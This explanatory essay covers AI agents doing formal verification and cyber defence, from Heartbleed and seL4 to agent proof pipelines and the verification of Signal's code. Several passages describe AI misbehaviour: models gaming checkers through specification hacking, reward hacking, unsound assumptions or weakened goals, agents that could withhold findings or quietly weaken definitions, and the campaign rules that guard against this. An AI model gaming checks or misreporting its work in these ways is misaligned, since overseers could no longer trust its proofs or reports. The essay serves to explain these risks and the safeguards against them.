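# Using aligned AI systems for formal verification and cyber defence

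## What are formal verification and cyber defence, and why give them to AI systems?

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement for every input the requirement covers. Cyber defence is broader and means protecting computer systems from attackers. It involves finding weaknesses in software, repairing them or rewriting the code, and detecting and responding to break-ins. Both are slow and require expertise. Several researchers and at least one public funder now want to give much of this work to AI agents, which are AI models that work in a loop with tools such as a compiler, a shell or a proof checker. The same people often doubt that such systems deserve much trust, but they argue that some of the work requires little trust in the AI that produced it, because somebody else can check the result completely. It is harder to say how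 much of the work can be checked this way.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library of encryption code on which many web, mail and database servers rely. Version 1.0.1, released in March 2012, added a small feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still there by sending it a short message and getting the same content back. The message contains that content (the payload) and a two-byte field giving the payload's length. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) explains that OpenSSL copied back the number of bytes given in the length field without checking it against the payload that had actually arrived. An attacker could send one byte, give its length as 65,535, and receive that byte followed by about 64 kilobytes of adjacent data from the server's memory, and could repeat the request at will. An official US alert, US-CERT's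 *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*, listed secret keys, user names and passwords among the data that might leak.

The missing comparison was a bug, a mistake in a program. Many bugs are only a nuisance, but this one was a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. Sending a heartbeat request that overstated the length of its payload was an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability. The patch, a change to the software meant to remove the flaw, added one check that discards any heartbeat request whose stated length exceeds that of its payload.

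This episode involved all the jobs of cyber defence. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014, two years after the release, and the security firm Codenomicon found it independently twelve days later. Writing the patch was the small part of the repair, because operators then had to install it. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first; almost two months after the disclosure, 3% still were. In a controlled trial, written warnings to operators raised patching by 47%. Repair can also mean rewriting a component so that a whole class of flaw cannot occur in it, which is where formal verification is used.

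Defenders also had to detect and respond to attacks. In traffic recorded at four sites, Durumeric and colleagues found no attempted attacks before the disclosure on 7 April, but attempts from almost 700 sources afterwards, the first within 24 hours. Operators had to replace their keys as well as install the patch, because the old keys might have leaked. Only 10% of the sites still vulnerable after two days replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old private key, so the new certificates made them no safer.

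### Testing and proof

One test would have exposed the Heartbleed bug. When Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet for it, they identified the vulnerable servers by sending each server a single malformed message. But someone has to think of that message or find it by generating inputs in bulk, and there are far too many possible messages to try them all. A payload of only 20 bytes can take 2<sup>160</sup> values. Testers therefore try only a sample, and when a program passes, they know it behaved well on those inputs but can only infer that it will behave well on others.

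The inference can be reasonable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, if conditions stay the same. The figure may no longer hold if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. Testing is less reliable for software under attack, because attackers look for the inputs that testers left out.

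A proof covers all the inputs at once, in the way that school algebra establishes (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² without trying any numbers. It needs a specification, the precise statement of what the program must do or never do. For the heartbeat, the heart of one is an inequality that appears in NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed*, a description of the flaw by the American standards institute:

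1 + 2 + payload + 16 ≤ length of the record received

The terms on the left are the byte for the message type, the two bytes for the length field, the sender's stated payload length, and the minimum padding. Proving that the faulty code never reads past the end of the message would require this inequality. Nothing in the code guarantees it, so the proof attempt fails exactly where the check is missing.

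People write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle that checks them mechanically. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes the process in Coq. The user enters "tactics", which are elementary proof steps, and the assistant uses them to build a complete proof object. A small component called the kernel then re-checks that object, and whether the proof is accepted depends only on this check. Bugs elsewhere in the assistant may waste the user's time, but they cannot cause a false theorem to be accepted if the kernel is sound.

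The kernel is one part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to guarantee what it is supposed to. Leroy describes the trusted base of CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) with a proof that its translations preserve the meaning of the source. Anyone relying on that proof must still trust the mathematical descriptions of the source and target languages, the parser, assembler and linker that he had not verified, the tools that turned his Coq text into a runnable program, and Coq itself. He worries least about Coq and most about the language descriptions, because no proof can establish that a description matches what programmers and standards mean.

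*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) gives a rough measure of how many defects proof finds that use and testing miss. It concerns a microkernel, the small innermost part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware. Before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects. Verification found another 144, nine out of ten of the known defects in that code. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of proof, because the first 16 were found through ordinary use rather than systematic testing. None of the 144 was a deep design error, since the team had already found those when it verified the design.

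### The price of doing it by hand

Klein and colleagues wrote three descriptions of seL4: an abstract specification of what each system call does, a detailed executable design, and the C program. They then proved in Isabelle that each description *refines* the one above it, meaning that the more abstract version permits everything the more detailed version can do. Refinement carries over from step to step, so the C program does only what the abstract specification permits. Most of the labour went into invariants, facts that must hold before and after every operation, such as "each reference points to an object of the expected type". There were more than 150 invariants, many of them interdependent.

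seL4 has 8,700 lines of C. Its proof, including libraries and generated parts, has 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 23 for each line of C. Design and coding took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and 9 into reusable tools and libraries. Klein and colleagues expected that proving a second microkernel by the same method would take only 6 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives a total of about 25 person-years because it also counts design, documentation and implementation, so people cite both figures.

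For CompCert, Leroy reports 42,000 lines of Coq and about 3 person-years of work. About 14% of those lines define the compiler's algorithms and 76% are proof, which is more than five lines of proof for each line of algorithm. Later figures are larger because CompCert has grown. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, gives 50,000 lines and 4 person-years, and *Formal Verification of Compilers*, a set of slides from Portland State University, gives about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years as of 2018. A person-year is the work one person does in a year, so it is a poor guide to how long a project takes. Leroy's 3 person-years were spread over five years, and ten people could in principle do 20 person-years of work in two years.

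Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA in which formally proven components, including seL4, withstood sustained attack by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. She also identifies an obstacle in that the effort of proof has historically scaled badly with the size of the system. Most software in everyday use is far larger than seL4's 8,700 lines, and it changes every week.

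### The argument from cheap checking

The case for bringing in AI starts from an asymmetry between writing a proof and checking one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, put it at the centre of their proposal, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Proofs are hard to find. A proof is a string of symbols, and an alphabet of *k* symbols allows *k*<sup>*n*</sup> strings of length *n*, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length.
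2. Proofs are cheap to check. A checker for Metamath, a system that can express all of mainstream mathematics, fits into 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.
3. AI systems can make the search much cheaper.
4. The checker's verdict depends on the statement and the proof, and not on who or what wrote the proof. People can therefore rely on the work of an author whom they do not trust, as long as they trust the checker and have settled the statement themselves.

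In 2023 the third step was largely a forecast. Tegmark and Omohundro pointed to an OpenAI model that proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems in 2020 and a Meta system that reached 82.6% two years later. Those were mathematical theorems rather than claims about a server or an operating system. AI agents produced proofs about real software later.

The other steps owe nothing to AI, and engineers had already built on them. CompCert itself has a neat instance. A compiler must fit a program's many variables into the processor's few registers so that no two variables in use at the same time share one. Good assignments are hard to find, and the procedure that finds them is hard to prove correct. Leroy did not try. He left the procedure unverified and wrote a small checker, with a proof of its own, that inspects every assignment the procedure produces and stops the compilation if it finds a clash. He states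 the general condition for such a checker, where *S* is the source program, *C* the compiled code, and *S* ≈ *C* means that *C* preserves the behaviour of *S*:

Validate(*S*, *C*) = true ⟹ *S* ≈ *C*

The formula holds no matter how *C* was produced, whether by a clever algorithm, a careless programmer or an AI agent with goals of its own.

Proof checking does not guarantee a useful result, though. Leroy remarks that a compiler that answers every program with an error message counts as verified, although it is useless. Likewise, the helper system (the AI system to which people give the verification or defence work) may fail to produce a proof, or withhold one. But it cannot pass off a wrong proof as a right one unless the checker has a soundness bug, an error that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. The checker also does not establish whether the statement was worth proving. Klein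 and colleagues concede that their proof leaves the program with exactly the bugs that the specification has. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI only assisting.

### Where defence has no such check

If an agent searching a program for vulnerabilities finds one, it can hand over an exploit that anyone can run in a sealed environment to see whether it works. A working exploit is nearly as good as a proof. If the agent reports that it found nothing, there is nothing to check. Its report would look the same whether it had searched well or badly, just as a report of nine flaws would look the same if the agent had found a tenth and left it out. Simple tools that are incapable of deception can also miss flaws. The scanner that Durumeric and colleagues used for Heartbleed recorded a server as safe whenever the test timed out, and so missed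 between 6.5% and 10.5% of cases. They discovered this only by comparing repeated scans.

Patches are an intermediate case. In principle, someone could prove that a patch removes a flaw and leaves everything else working, because that is a claim about a program. But most programs have no specification to prove it against, so maintainers rely on tests and on reading the code instead.

Responding to a live attack is the defensive task where proof helps least. Whether to disconnect a server depends on what the intruder has already done, what the intruder will do next, and what the disconnection will disrupt, and a proof checker can't determine any of these from a program's text. The evidence is also incomplete. Durumeric and colleagues could search old traffic from only four sites, so their search couldn't show what had happened elsewhere, and US-CERT could only advise operators to assume that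 every key generated with a vulnerable version was compromised. In principle, one could build a mathematical model of the network and its attackers and prove that a response is safe within that model, but the proof would be only as reliable as the model. An agent that does this work also needs the power to shut down machines and change credentials, which an intruder would want too. It therefore matters a good deal whether the agent is aligned, meaning that it reliably tries to do what its overseers intend, even when nobody is checking.

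### Where the proposal came from

Two lines of thought lead to giving this work to AI systems, and they make opposite assumptions about trust. The first tries to avoid trusting the AI system at all. It goes back to proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. A program arrives with a proof that it obeys some rule, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. As Leroy puts it, there is then "no need to trust the code producer". Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, who had written on safe autonomous technology in 2013, extended the idea well beyond the modest rules of Necula's time. They wanted proofs for security software, privacy protocols and critical infrastructure, and eventually for controlling AI systems more capable than people.

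Dalrymple and colleagues turned this into a general scheme the following year. In their scheme, a "guaranteed safe" AI system comes with a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which supplies a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, relative to the model. They require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. This is extremely hard for a system acting in the open world, but a program like CompCert only needs descriptions of two languages, so software is a natural place to begin.

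The other line of argument assumes that some AI systems will be trustworthy enough to use, and concerns what their owners should do with them. Karnofsky (2022) argues in *Racing through a minefield* that if careful developers abstain from AI, careless ones will probably end up with the stronger systems. He concludes that careful developers may need capable AI of their own to help stop the others from deploying misaligned systems, or to stop those systems from causing a catastrophe. Repairing the world's software fits this aim because it leaves fewer targets for any attacker, human or AI. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) lists fixing cyber vulnerabilities among the ways of "hardening" society against people who misuse AI.

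The two lines have come together in *Safeguarded AI*, a British programme for which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has set aside £59 million. Its founding thesis of early 2024 belonged to the first line and held that powerful AI should reach critical uses only through a mathematical "gatekeeper". By late 2025 the plan had changed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple said that general AI models were improving so fast that specialised ones were no longer worth funding. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He also saw a use for proof checkers in training AI models. A model can "reward hack" a set of tests by passing them without doing the task, but this is much harder when a proof checker's kernel accepts only a proof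 that covers all cases.

Ammann, who has since taken over as director, also attributes the change to timely international agreement on gatekeepers having become less likely. The programme would instead work on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It moved £18 million from training models to building proof tools, and now funds teams to produce security-critical components with machine-checked proofs of their main properties, with AI doing much of the work. She assumes in her plan that nobody has to trust the AI agents blindly, but lists as an open question how much they can contribute if they are not "aligned and reliable". The programme is also monitoring whether the leading models stay steerable through 2030.

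## How does an AI system prove that a program is correct?

An AI agent builds a proof in roughly the order that the seL4 engineers followed by hand. A person, or an agent whose work a person reviews, states what the program must do. A tool translates the code into a form that the prover can process. The agent then breaks the goal into smaller statements, proves them and submits the proof to a checker. If the checker rejects it, the agent reads the error, repairs the proof and submits it again. A one-line program can show how several of these steps work and where they can go wrong.

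### Stating the requirement

A formal requirement usually has two parts. The precondition is what must be true before a piece of code runs, and the postcondition is what must be true afterwards. With the code between them they form a Hoare triple, after the computer scientist Tony Hoare:

{*P*} *C* {*Q*}

This means that if *P* is true and *C* runs, then *Q* is true when *C* finishes. A stronger version also requires *C* to finish without crashing. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from seL4 in which *C* swaps the contents of two slots holding access rights. *P* states that both slots are valid and that memory contains no dangling pointers (references to objects that no longer exist). *Q* states that there are still no dangling pointers after the swap.

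Now suppose that a program needs the midpoint of two whole numbers, *low* and *high*, and stores them as 32-bit signed integers. The largest such integer is 2,147,483,647; call it *M*. The obvious code adds the numbers and halves the sum:

{0 ≤ *low* ≤ *high* ≤ *M*}  *mid* = (*low* + *high*)/2  {*mid* is the average of *low* and *high*, rounded down}

The postcondition matters only if the addition succeeds, so the proof must also establish that *low* + *high* ≤ *M*. A statement that must be established along the way is called a proof obligation. The precondition doesn't guarantee this one. If *low* is 1.5 billion and *high* is 2.0 billion, both values are legal, but their sum of 3.5 billion is more than *M*. On a machine where integers wrap around, the sum becomes −794,967,296 and the computed midpoint is −397,483,648. The obligation is therefore false and can't be proved.

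The usual repair is to compute *low* + (*high* − *low*)/2 instead. It has three operations, and the precondition covers each of them:

- 0 ≤ *high* − *low* ≤ *high* ≤ *M*, so the subtraction stays in range.
- 0 ≤ (*high* − *low*)/2 ≤ *high* − *low*, so the division does too.
- *low* ≤ *low* + (*high* − *low*)/2 ≤ *high* ≤ *M*, so the final addition does too.

With the same two numbers, the result is 1.5 billion plus 0.25 billion, or 1.75 billion, which is correct. The first line depends on *low* being at least 0. If *low* were −2 billion and *high* 2 billion, the subtraction would give 4 billion and overflow.

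### Translating the code

A careless translation would hide this bug by treating the program's integers as unbounded, as they are in ordinary mathematics. The two midpoint formulas would then always agree, so a prover would accept the faulty one. The proof would be valid, but it would not apply to the program as it runs on a 32-bit machine.

Aeneas, a tool that translates programs from the language Rust into Lean, avoids this by making every possible failure explicit. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, describe how it works. A companion tool, Charon, takes an intermediate form of the program from the Rust compiler, and Aeneas turns that into Lean functions in which each operation that might fail has a line of its own. The faulty midpoint would come out roughly like this:

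```
let sum ← low + high
sum / 2
```

The arrow means "continue if this succeeded, otherwise the whole function fails". To prove the stronger version of the triple, the agent must show that the failing case cannot happen, which is true for this code.

Rust suits this method because its ownership rules stop two parts of a program from changing the same memory at once. Aeneas can therefore represent a change to memory as a function that returns a new value, so the agent avoids most of the reasoning about pointers that made older proofs about C so laborious. However, Aeneas has only limited support for "unsafe" Rust, where the programmer switches off some of the compiler's checks, and none for raw pointers or concurrency, so people have to model unsupported functions by hand. The proof also depends on the translation being correct. One way to gain confidence in the translation is to run the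 original and translated programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for 2,045 small Rust programs.

### Finding loop invariants and lemmas

Binary search uses midpoints to look for a value *t* in a sorted list, repeatedly halving the range of positions, from *low* to *high*, where *t* could be. The number of rounds depends on the input, so a proof can't step through them one by one. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first round and after every round. A suitable invariant for binary search is "0 ≤ *low*, *high* is at most the last position, and if *t* is in the list, its position is between *low* and *high*."

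The agent has to prove three things about the invariant. First, it holds at the start, because the range is the whole list. Second, each pass through the loop preserves it. If the middle value is smaller than *t*, everything before it is smaller too, because the list is sorted, so the program can discard that half without losing *t*. Third, the invariant gives the right answer if the search runs out of positions. When *low* has passed *high*, no positions remain, so *t* isn't in the list. The agent also has to prove separately that the loop ends, which follows from the range shrinking on every pass. The precondition for the midpoint calculation holds because the invariant includes 0 ≤ *low* and the loop runs only while *low* ≤ *high*.

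Finding a good invariant is often the hardest part, because an invariant can be true on every real run and still be too weak to prove the program correct. For example, binary search never makes *low* negative, but if the agent leaves 0 ≤ *low* out of the invariant, the prover must consider values such as *low* = −2 billion, and the proof fails on an overflow that could never occur.

Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, built a tool that looks for such gaps before the agent starts proving. It runs a Python copy of the algorithm on random inputs and reports any part of the invariant that turns out false. It also alters the values in states from real runs, keeps the altered states that still satisfy the invariant, and checks whether the next round breaks the property to be proved. It then repeats this with parts of the invariant removed, to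 find which parts the proof needs. These checks don't prove anything, but they take little compute and save the agent from trying to prove something false. Wesselink and colleagues used the tool on seven obligations that every other technique had failed to prove, and all seven statements turned out to be false.

The agent also has to break larger goals into lemmas, which are smaller theorems that later proofs can cite. Wesselink and colleagues used more than 2,300 lemmas to verify 37 algorithms, mostly graph algorithms. A difficult fact is easier to prove in the small context of a separate lemma, and the agent has to prove it only once.

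### Solvers and proof assistants

The tool determines how much of the remaining work the agent has to do. In Dafny, and in Verus, a similar tool for Rust, the agent writes preconditions, postconditions and invariants into the program itself. The tool turns them into logical formulas and passes these to an automatic solver, such as Z3 in Dafny's case, which would prove the midpoint inequalities without help. In Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, the agent writes the proof, although automatic tactics can handle routine steps. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes the choice as a trade-off, because more automation makes proofs quicker to write but limits what they can express.

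Solvers can also run out of time on a true statement, and small changes in how the author arranges the proof can determine whether they do. Wesselink and colleagues had this problem with the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which finds the points in a network that every route to a given place must pass through. Even after they had hidden some of the definitions from Z3, it timed out on 36 proof obligations in the main routine. They then hid all the large definitions and supplied the few facts that Z3 needed through separate lemmas. This eliminated the timeouts and cut the solver's workload from about 2.1 billion units to 144 million, without changing the algorithm or its specification.

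When Dafny times out, a person has to guess why the solver didn't finish. A proof assistant reports which step failed and what was left to prove, and that feedback suits an AI agent well.

### Submitting, reading the error, repairing

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested how well an agent can prove lemmas with this feedback alone. Their system, Aria, gives a lemma to Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, which ran on the model Claude Opus 4.7 in these tests. The prompt contains little more than the lemma's name, and Aria never tells the agent how to prove it. The agent reads the source file to find the statement and the definitions it depends on, then writes a proof into the file. When the agent ends its turn, Aria checks the proof with Coq. If Coq rejects it, Aria returns the failing step, the error message and the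 unproved goal, and the agent tries again, up to thirty times. Other checks stop the agent from leaving the proof unfinished or assuming the result as an axiom.

The main test was Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs in which several threads share memory. Iris took more than a decade to develop, and a single lemma can take an expert days to prove. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules, but Iris is public, so many of the human proofs may have been in the model's training data. Aria also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet carried over to the unfinished Lean version of Iris. Training data is less likely to explain this second result, though it may still have included the Coq originals.

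A proof can be rejected because the statement itself is false, even if the agent made no mistake. While working on Microsoft's encryption code, an agent used by Ho and colleagues could not prove a check in the program that a certain value was always below a limit *Q*. The agent found a case where the value equalled *Q*, and it completed the proof after the check was corrected to "at most *Q*". Agents therefore need to be able to report when a statement is false, as well as prove true ones.

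### Verification campaigns

An agent that can change the statement, the program or the assumptions has easier ways to satisfy the checker than finding a proof. Ho and colleagues report that models still try to "cheat" with unsound assumptions or weakened goals. They therefore divide the work into what they call verification campaigns, which have four stages:

1. **Formalise the standard.** An expert or an agent writes the published encryption standard in Lean, line by line where possible, so that people can compare the two. The Lean version can run, so the team also tests it on the official examples.
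2. **Survey the code.** Agents study the Rust program, its public functions, its tests and its translation into Lean.
3. **Build the scaffold.** Agents write a theorem statement for every Rust function, with its preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants, but leave all the proofs blank. This brings missing preconditions to light before anybody has built on them. The stage ends with a review of the main theorems.
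4. **Complete the proofs.** Agents fill in the blanks, many of them in parallel. This is the most expensive stage.

At each stage, agents may work only on a listed set of files, and people and independent agents review the work to decide when the stage is complete. During the proof stage, agents may not edit the specification, the axioms or the program. If one of these seems wrong, the agent has to report it, and a person has to approve any change. This lets people spend their reviewing time on the standard and the main theorems.

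Wesselink and colleagues use a similar rule in Dafny. Once a person has approved the preconditions and postconditions, a tool locks them and every definition they rely on. If the definitions weren't locked, an agent could weaken the definition of "connected" in a library file without changing the text of the requirement.

Ho and colleagues put the average cost of verifying code from scratch this way at a few dollars per line of Rust, though it varies a lot between algorithms and models. The cost is falling quickly. Three models attempted seven proofs that the team judged would each take a person hours. Only Claude Opus 5 finished all seven, each within a single session, and it was about 2.8 times faster and 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.8.

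### Training on checker feedback

A checker can help to train a model as well as to correct its work. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Someone normally has to supply the scores, but a proof checker produces them automatically. Tan trained open models on Dafny tasks in this way, using a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization and some variants. In its usual form, the model writes several answers to the same task, and the method compares each answer's score *r*<sub>*i*</sub> with those of the rest of the group:

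*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive *A*<sub>*i*</sub> more likely and answers with a negative *A*<sub>*i*</sub> less likely. If the answers all fail or all succeed, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing, so the tasks must be ones the model solves only some of the time.

Tan's first training run raised the verified score from 2.2% to 58.1%. Much of this gain came from what he calls specification hacking, in which the model exploits a weak requirement instead of solving the problem. If the only requirement is that the output be a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model see the errors reported by the verifier and try again. On this cleaner set, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

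Existing proofs are another source of training data. One research team replayed human seL4 proofs in Isabelle and recorded what remained to be proved before each step, so a five-step proof gave five examples. The team used these examples to train small models to suggest the next step.

### Searching at run time

A step predictor needs to be combined with a search, because one wrong step can ruin a proof. The system built by He et al. keeps a tree of partial proofs and always extends the one that its model rates most likely to succeed. Isabelle's tools repair some faulty steps and discard any branch for which they find a counterexample. If the search stalls, the system calls Sledgehammer, an older automatic prover, to try to finish the proof. The system proved up to 77.6% of the seL4 theorems in its test, compared with under 10% for an earlier project that also trained models on seL4.

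Ganguly and colleagues built EasyProver, a system in which a general model, Anthropic's Fable 5, directs the search for a proof with no further training. An agent can start others to try a different strategy or prove a lemma, and these can start more. Each has its own workspace and reports only what it found, so its failed attempts don't fill the memory of the agent that started it. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents.

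It isn't clear how much this structure matters. In Tan's tests, breaking tasks into parts and repairing them raised the same model's pass rate from 46.2% to 69.2% on a small set of Lean tasks. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, found more mixed results with newer models. A plain agent using GPT-5.4, which could search Lean's mathematics library and call the model up to 50 times, solved 95.0% of 423 Lean tasks. Yao's better tree search solved more of the moderately difficult tasks with less computation, but the plain agent did better on the hardest ones, where a long uninterrupted attempt seemed to matter most.

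### General agents and specialised provers

General models that write proofs in a loop with a checker now match or beat specialised systems on the benchmarks where both have results. Until recently, most researchers assumed that proof writing needed specialised models or a carefully designed strategy.

| Benchmark | Earlier specialised systems | General model in an agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| reglang (318 Coq theorems) | about one in eight | 100% (Kan and colleagues) |
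| VERINA (189 Lean tasks) | 15.9–24.3%; 68.8% with trained hierarchical search | 100% (Ganguly and colleagues) |
| AlgoVeri (77 Lean tasks) | 19.5–23.4%; 62.3% with trained hierarchical search | 100% (Ganguly and colleagues) |
| NTP4VC (600 proof obligations from industrial software) | 2.2–3.0% | 99.5% (Ganguly and colleagues) |

The comparison is uneven. Ganguly and colleagues count a task as resolved if their system proves the statement or proves it false, while most of the earlier figures count only proofs. This makes little difference on NTP4VC, where 588 of the 597 results were proofs. A larger problem is that the general models are newer and used far more computation. Specialised systems have also kept up on some benchmarks. Harmonic, a company that builds provers, had already resolved 96.8% of VERINA in 2025. Ganguly and colleagues did not test their model without its elaborate search,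 so their results can't show whether the model or the search was mainly responsible. Aria's results on reglang and Iris suggest that it is mostly the model, since Aria has no search beyond trying again.

Small specialised models may still be worth having where cost matters or the code is confidential. The models used by He et al. are small enough to run on modest hardware. Nobody in these studies has run a late-2026 general agent on the same seL4 test, so we don't know which would do better.

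High scores on these benchmarks are also weak evidence that a system can verify code with machine arithmetic. Ganguly and colleagues made a harder test by having an agent solve programming puzzles in Rust, translating the solutions with Aeneas, and having another agent write statements to prove about them. EasyProver proved only 52.7% of 2,000 statements when given half an hour for each. It proved 84.1% of those about edge cases but only 31.0% of the full contracts, which specify what a function requires and what it returns. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since a model wrote them. But the proofs also have to deal with overflow, array bounds and loops that change data in place, which are largely absent from handwritten benchmarks.

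### Whole repositories

Real software consists of many files that depend on one another, and a change in one can invalidate proofs in several others. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 43 multi-file Lean projects, adapted from existing software, with 2,705 specifications in total. A typical specification, for a small banking program, requires a newly created account to have a balance of zero. In the main version of the test, the agent must write both the code and the proofs, and a project counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification, since any unproved specification leaves room for a bug.

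The best agent solved 27 of the 43 projects. Ten others remained unsolved by every agent that Ye and colleagues tested, even when the agents were given working code and asked only for the proofs. The hard specifications tend to involve properties that span several modules, such as whether the parts of a protocol stay consistent with one another, or to need mathematics that the project itself defines. Agents usually tried to prove these specifications one at a time instead of building the library of shared lemmas they needed. Letting agents write the code helped on easier projects, because they could choose simpler algorithms that were easier to verify. On harder projects, agents rewrote code in one file and broke proofs in another.

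In everyday maintenance, by contrast, nobody has written the specification. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) adds a formal specification to each of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. It models only the code that changes, and describes the functions that code calls with axioms that are tested but not proved. It also relies on testing and AI auditors to check that the verified model matches the actual Python patch. A "verified" patch therefore gives a weaker guarantee than a proof about the Python code itself would.

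Unaided, Claude Opus 4.8 produced patches that passed the hidden tests in 85.0% of cases. The figure fell to 58.2% when AI auditors searched for inputs on which those patches behaved differently from the human fix. Given a correct formal specification, the agent passed the tests in about 95% of cases, and nearly all of those solutions also passed verification. Less than half of that improvement came from learning which functions to change.

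When the agent had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and those that failed usually covered only some of the behaviour the report asked for. The agent could generally verify its code against whatever specification it had written, even an incomplete one.

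## What real software have AI systems verified?

By late 2026, AI agents had written machine-checked proofs about code from the Signal messenger, several encryption libraries and a C compiler. Press headlines about such results tend to leave out which part of the code the proof covers, who stated the requirement, what the proof assumes and how much of the work people did. Readers need these details to judge the results.

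### Signal's messaging protocol

In November 2026 Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a team of AI agents that write specifications and proofs. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report using the agents to prove security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol used by the encrypted messaging app Signal. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol.

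The protocol begins with a handshake, PQXDH, in which two people agree on a shared secret. The recipient can be offline, because their phone has already left the necessary key material on a server. From then on, both phones keep changing their keys. A simplified version of this "ratchet" uses a function *H* that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse:

*k*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *H*(*k*<sub>*i*</sub>)

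Each phone encrypts message *i* with *k*<sub>*i*</sub> and then deletes that key. Suppose a thief copies *k*<sub>5</sub>. The thief can compute *k*<sub>6</sub> and the keys that follow, but can't work back to *k*<sub>4</sub>, so the earlier messages stay secret. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. To protect later messages as well, the phones regularly mix in a fresh secret *s* that they have just agreed on:

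*k*<sub>new</sub> = *H*(*k*<sub>old</sub>, *s*)

A thief who doesn't know *s* can no longer follow the conversation. This recovery is called post-compromise security. Libnanews' *Signal* points out that it doesn't stop an intruder who still has access to the phone's secrets, because they can read the new ones too. Signal's current design, the Triple Ratchet, also includes a component meant to resist quantum computers.

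DeepMind's agents proved both properties, along with the secrecy of the handshake and authentication, which means that an attacker can't pass off a message as someone else's. Some of the proofs are symbolic. They treat encryption as a perfect lock, so the attacker may intercept, alter and replay messages but can open one only with the right key. Others are computational, which is closer to reality. There the attacker is any program with a realistic amount of computing time, and the proof limits its chance of success, roughly as follows:

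chance of breaking the protocol ≤ sum of the chances of breaking each cryptographic building block + a negligible amount

The protocol is therefore secure if its building blocks are. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs cover only attackers with ordinary computers. The proof that the handshake stays secret from a future quantum attacker is symbolic, so it depends on the more idealised model of encryption.

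All these theorems are about the compiled program, the instructions that an AArch64 (64-bit Arm) processor executes. The agents first wrote a Lean model of the processor's instructions, registers and memory, and of how Linux runs a program. In such a model, an addition instruction sets one register to the sum of two others modulo 2<sup>64</sup>. The agents then proved that the program, running on this model, meets the specification. Anyone relying on the result has to trust the model but not the compiler, which proofs about source code usually assume is correct. Most of the work was linking the proof to the machine code. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million for the behaviour of the binary.

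ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that researchers drafted the specifications with the help of several AI models, and that human experts reviewed every one. Agents running on DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon model then searched for proofs, and a proof counted only if Lean's kernel accepted it against the approved specification. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. That is 250 lines of proof for each trusted line, but the trusted part is still three times as long as seL4's C code. Tom's Hardware quotes the team as concluding that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

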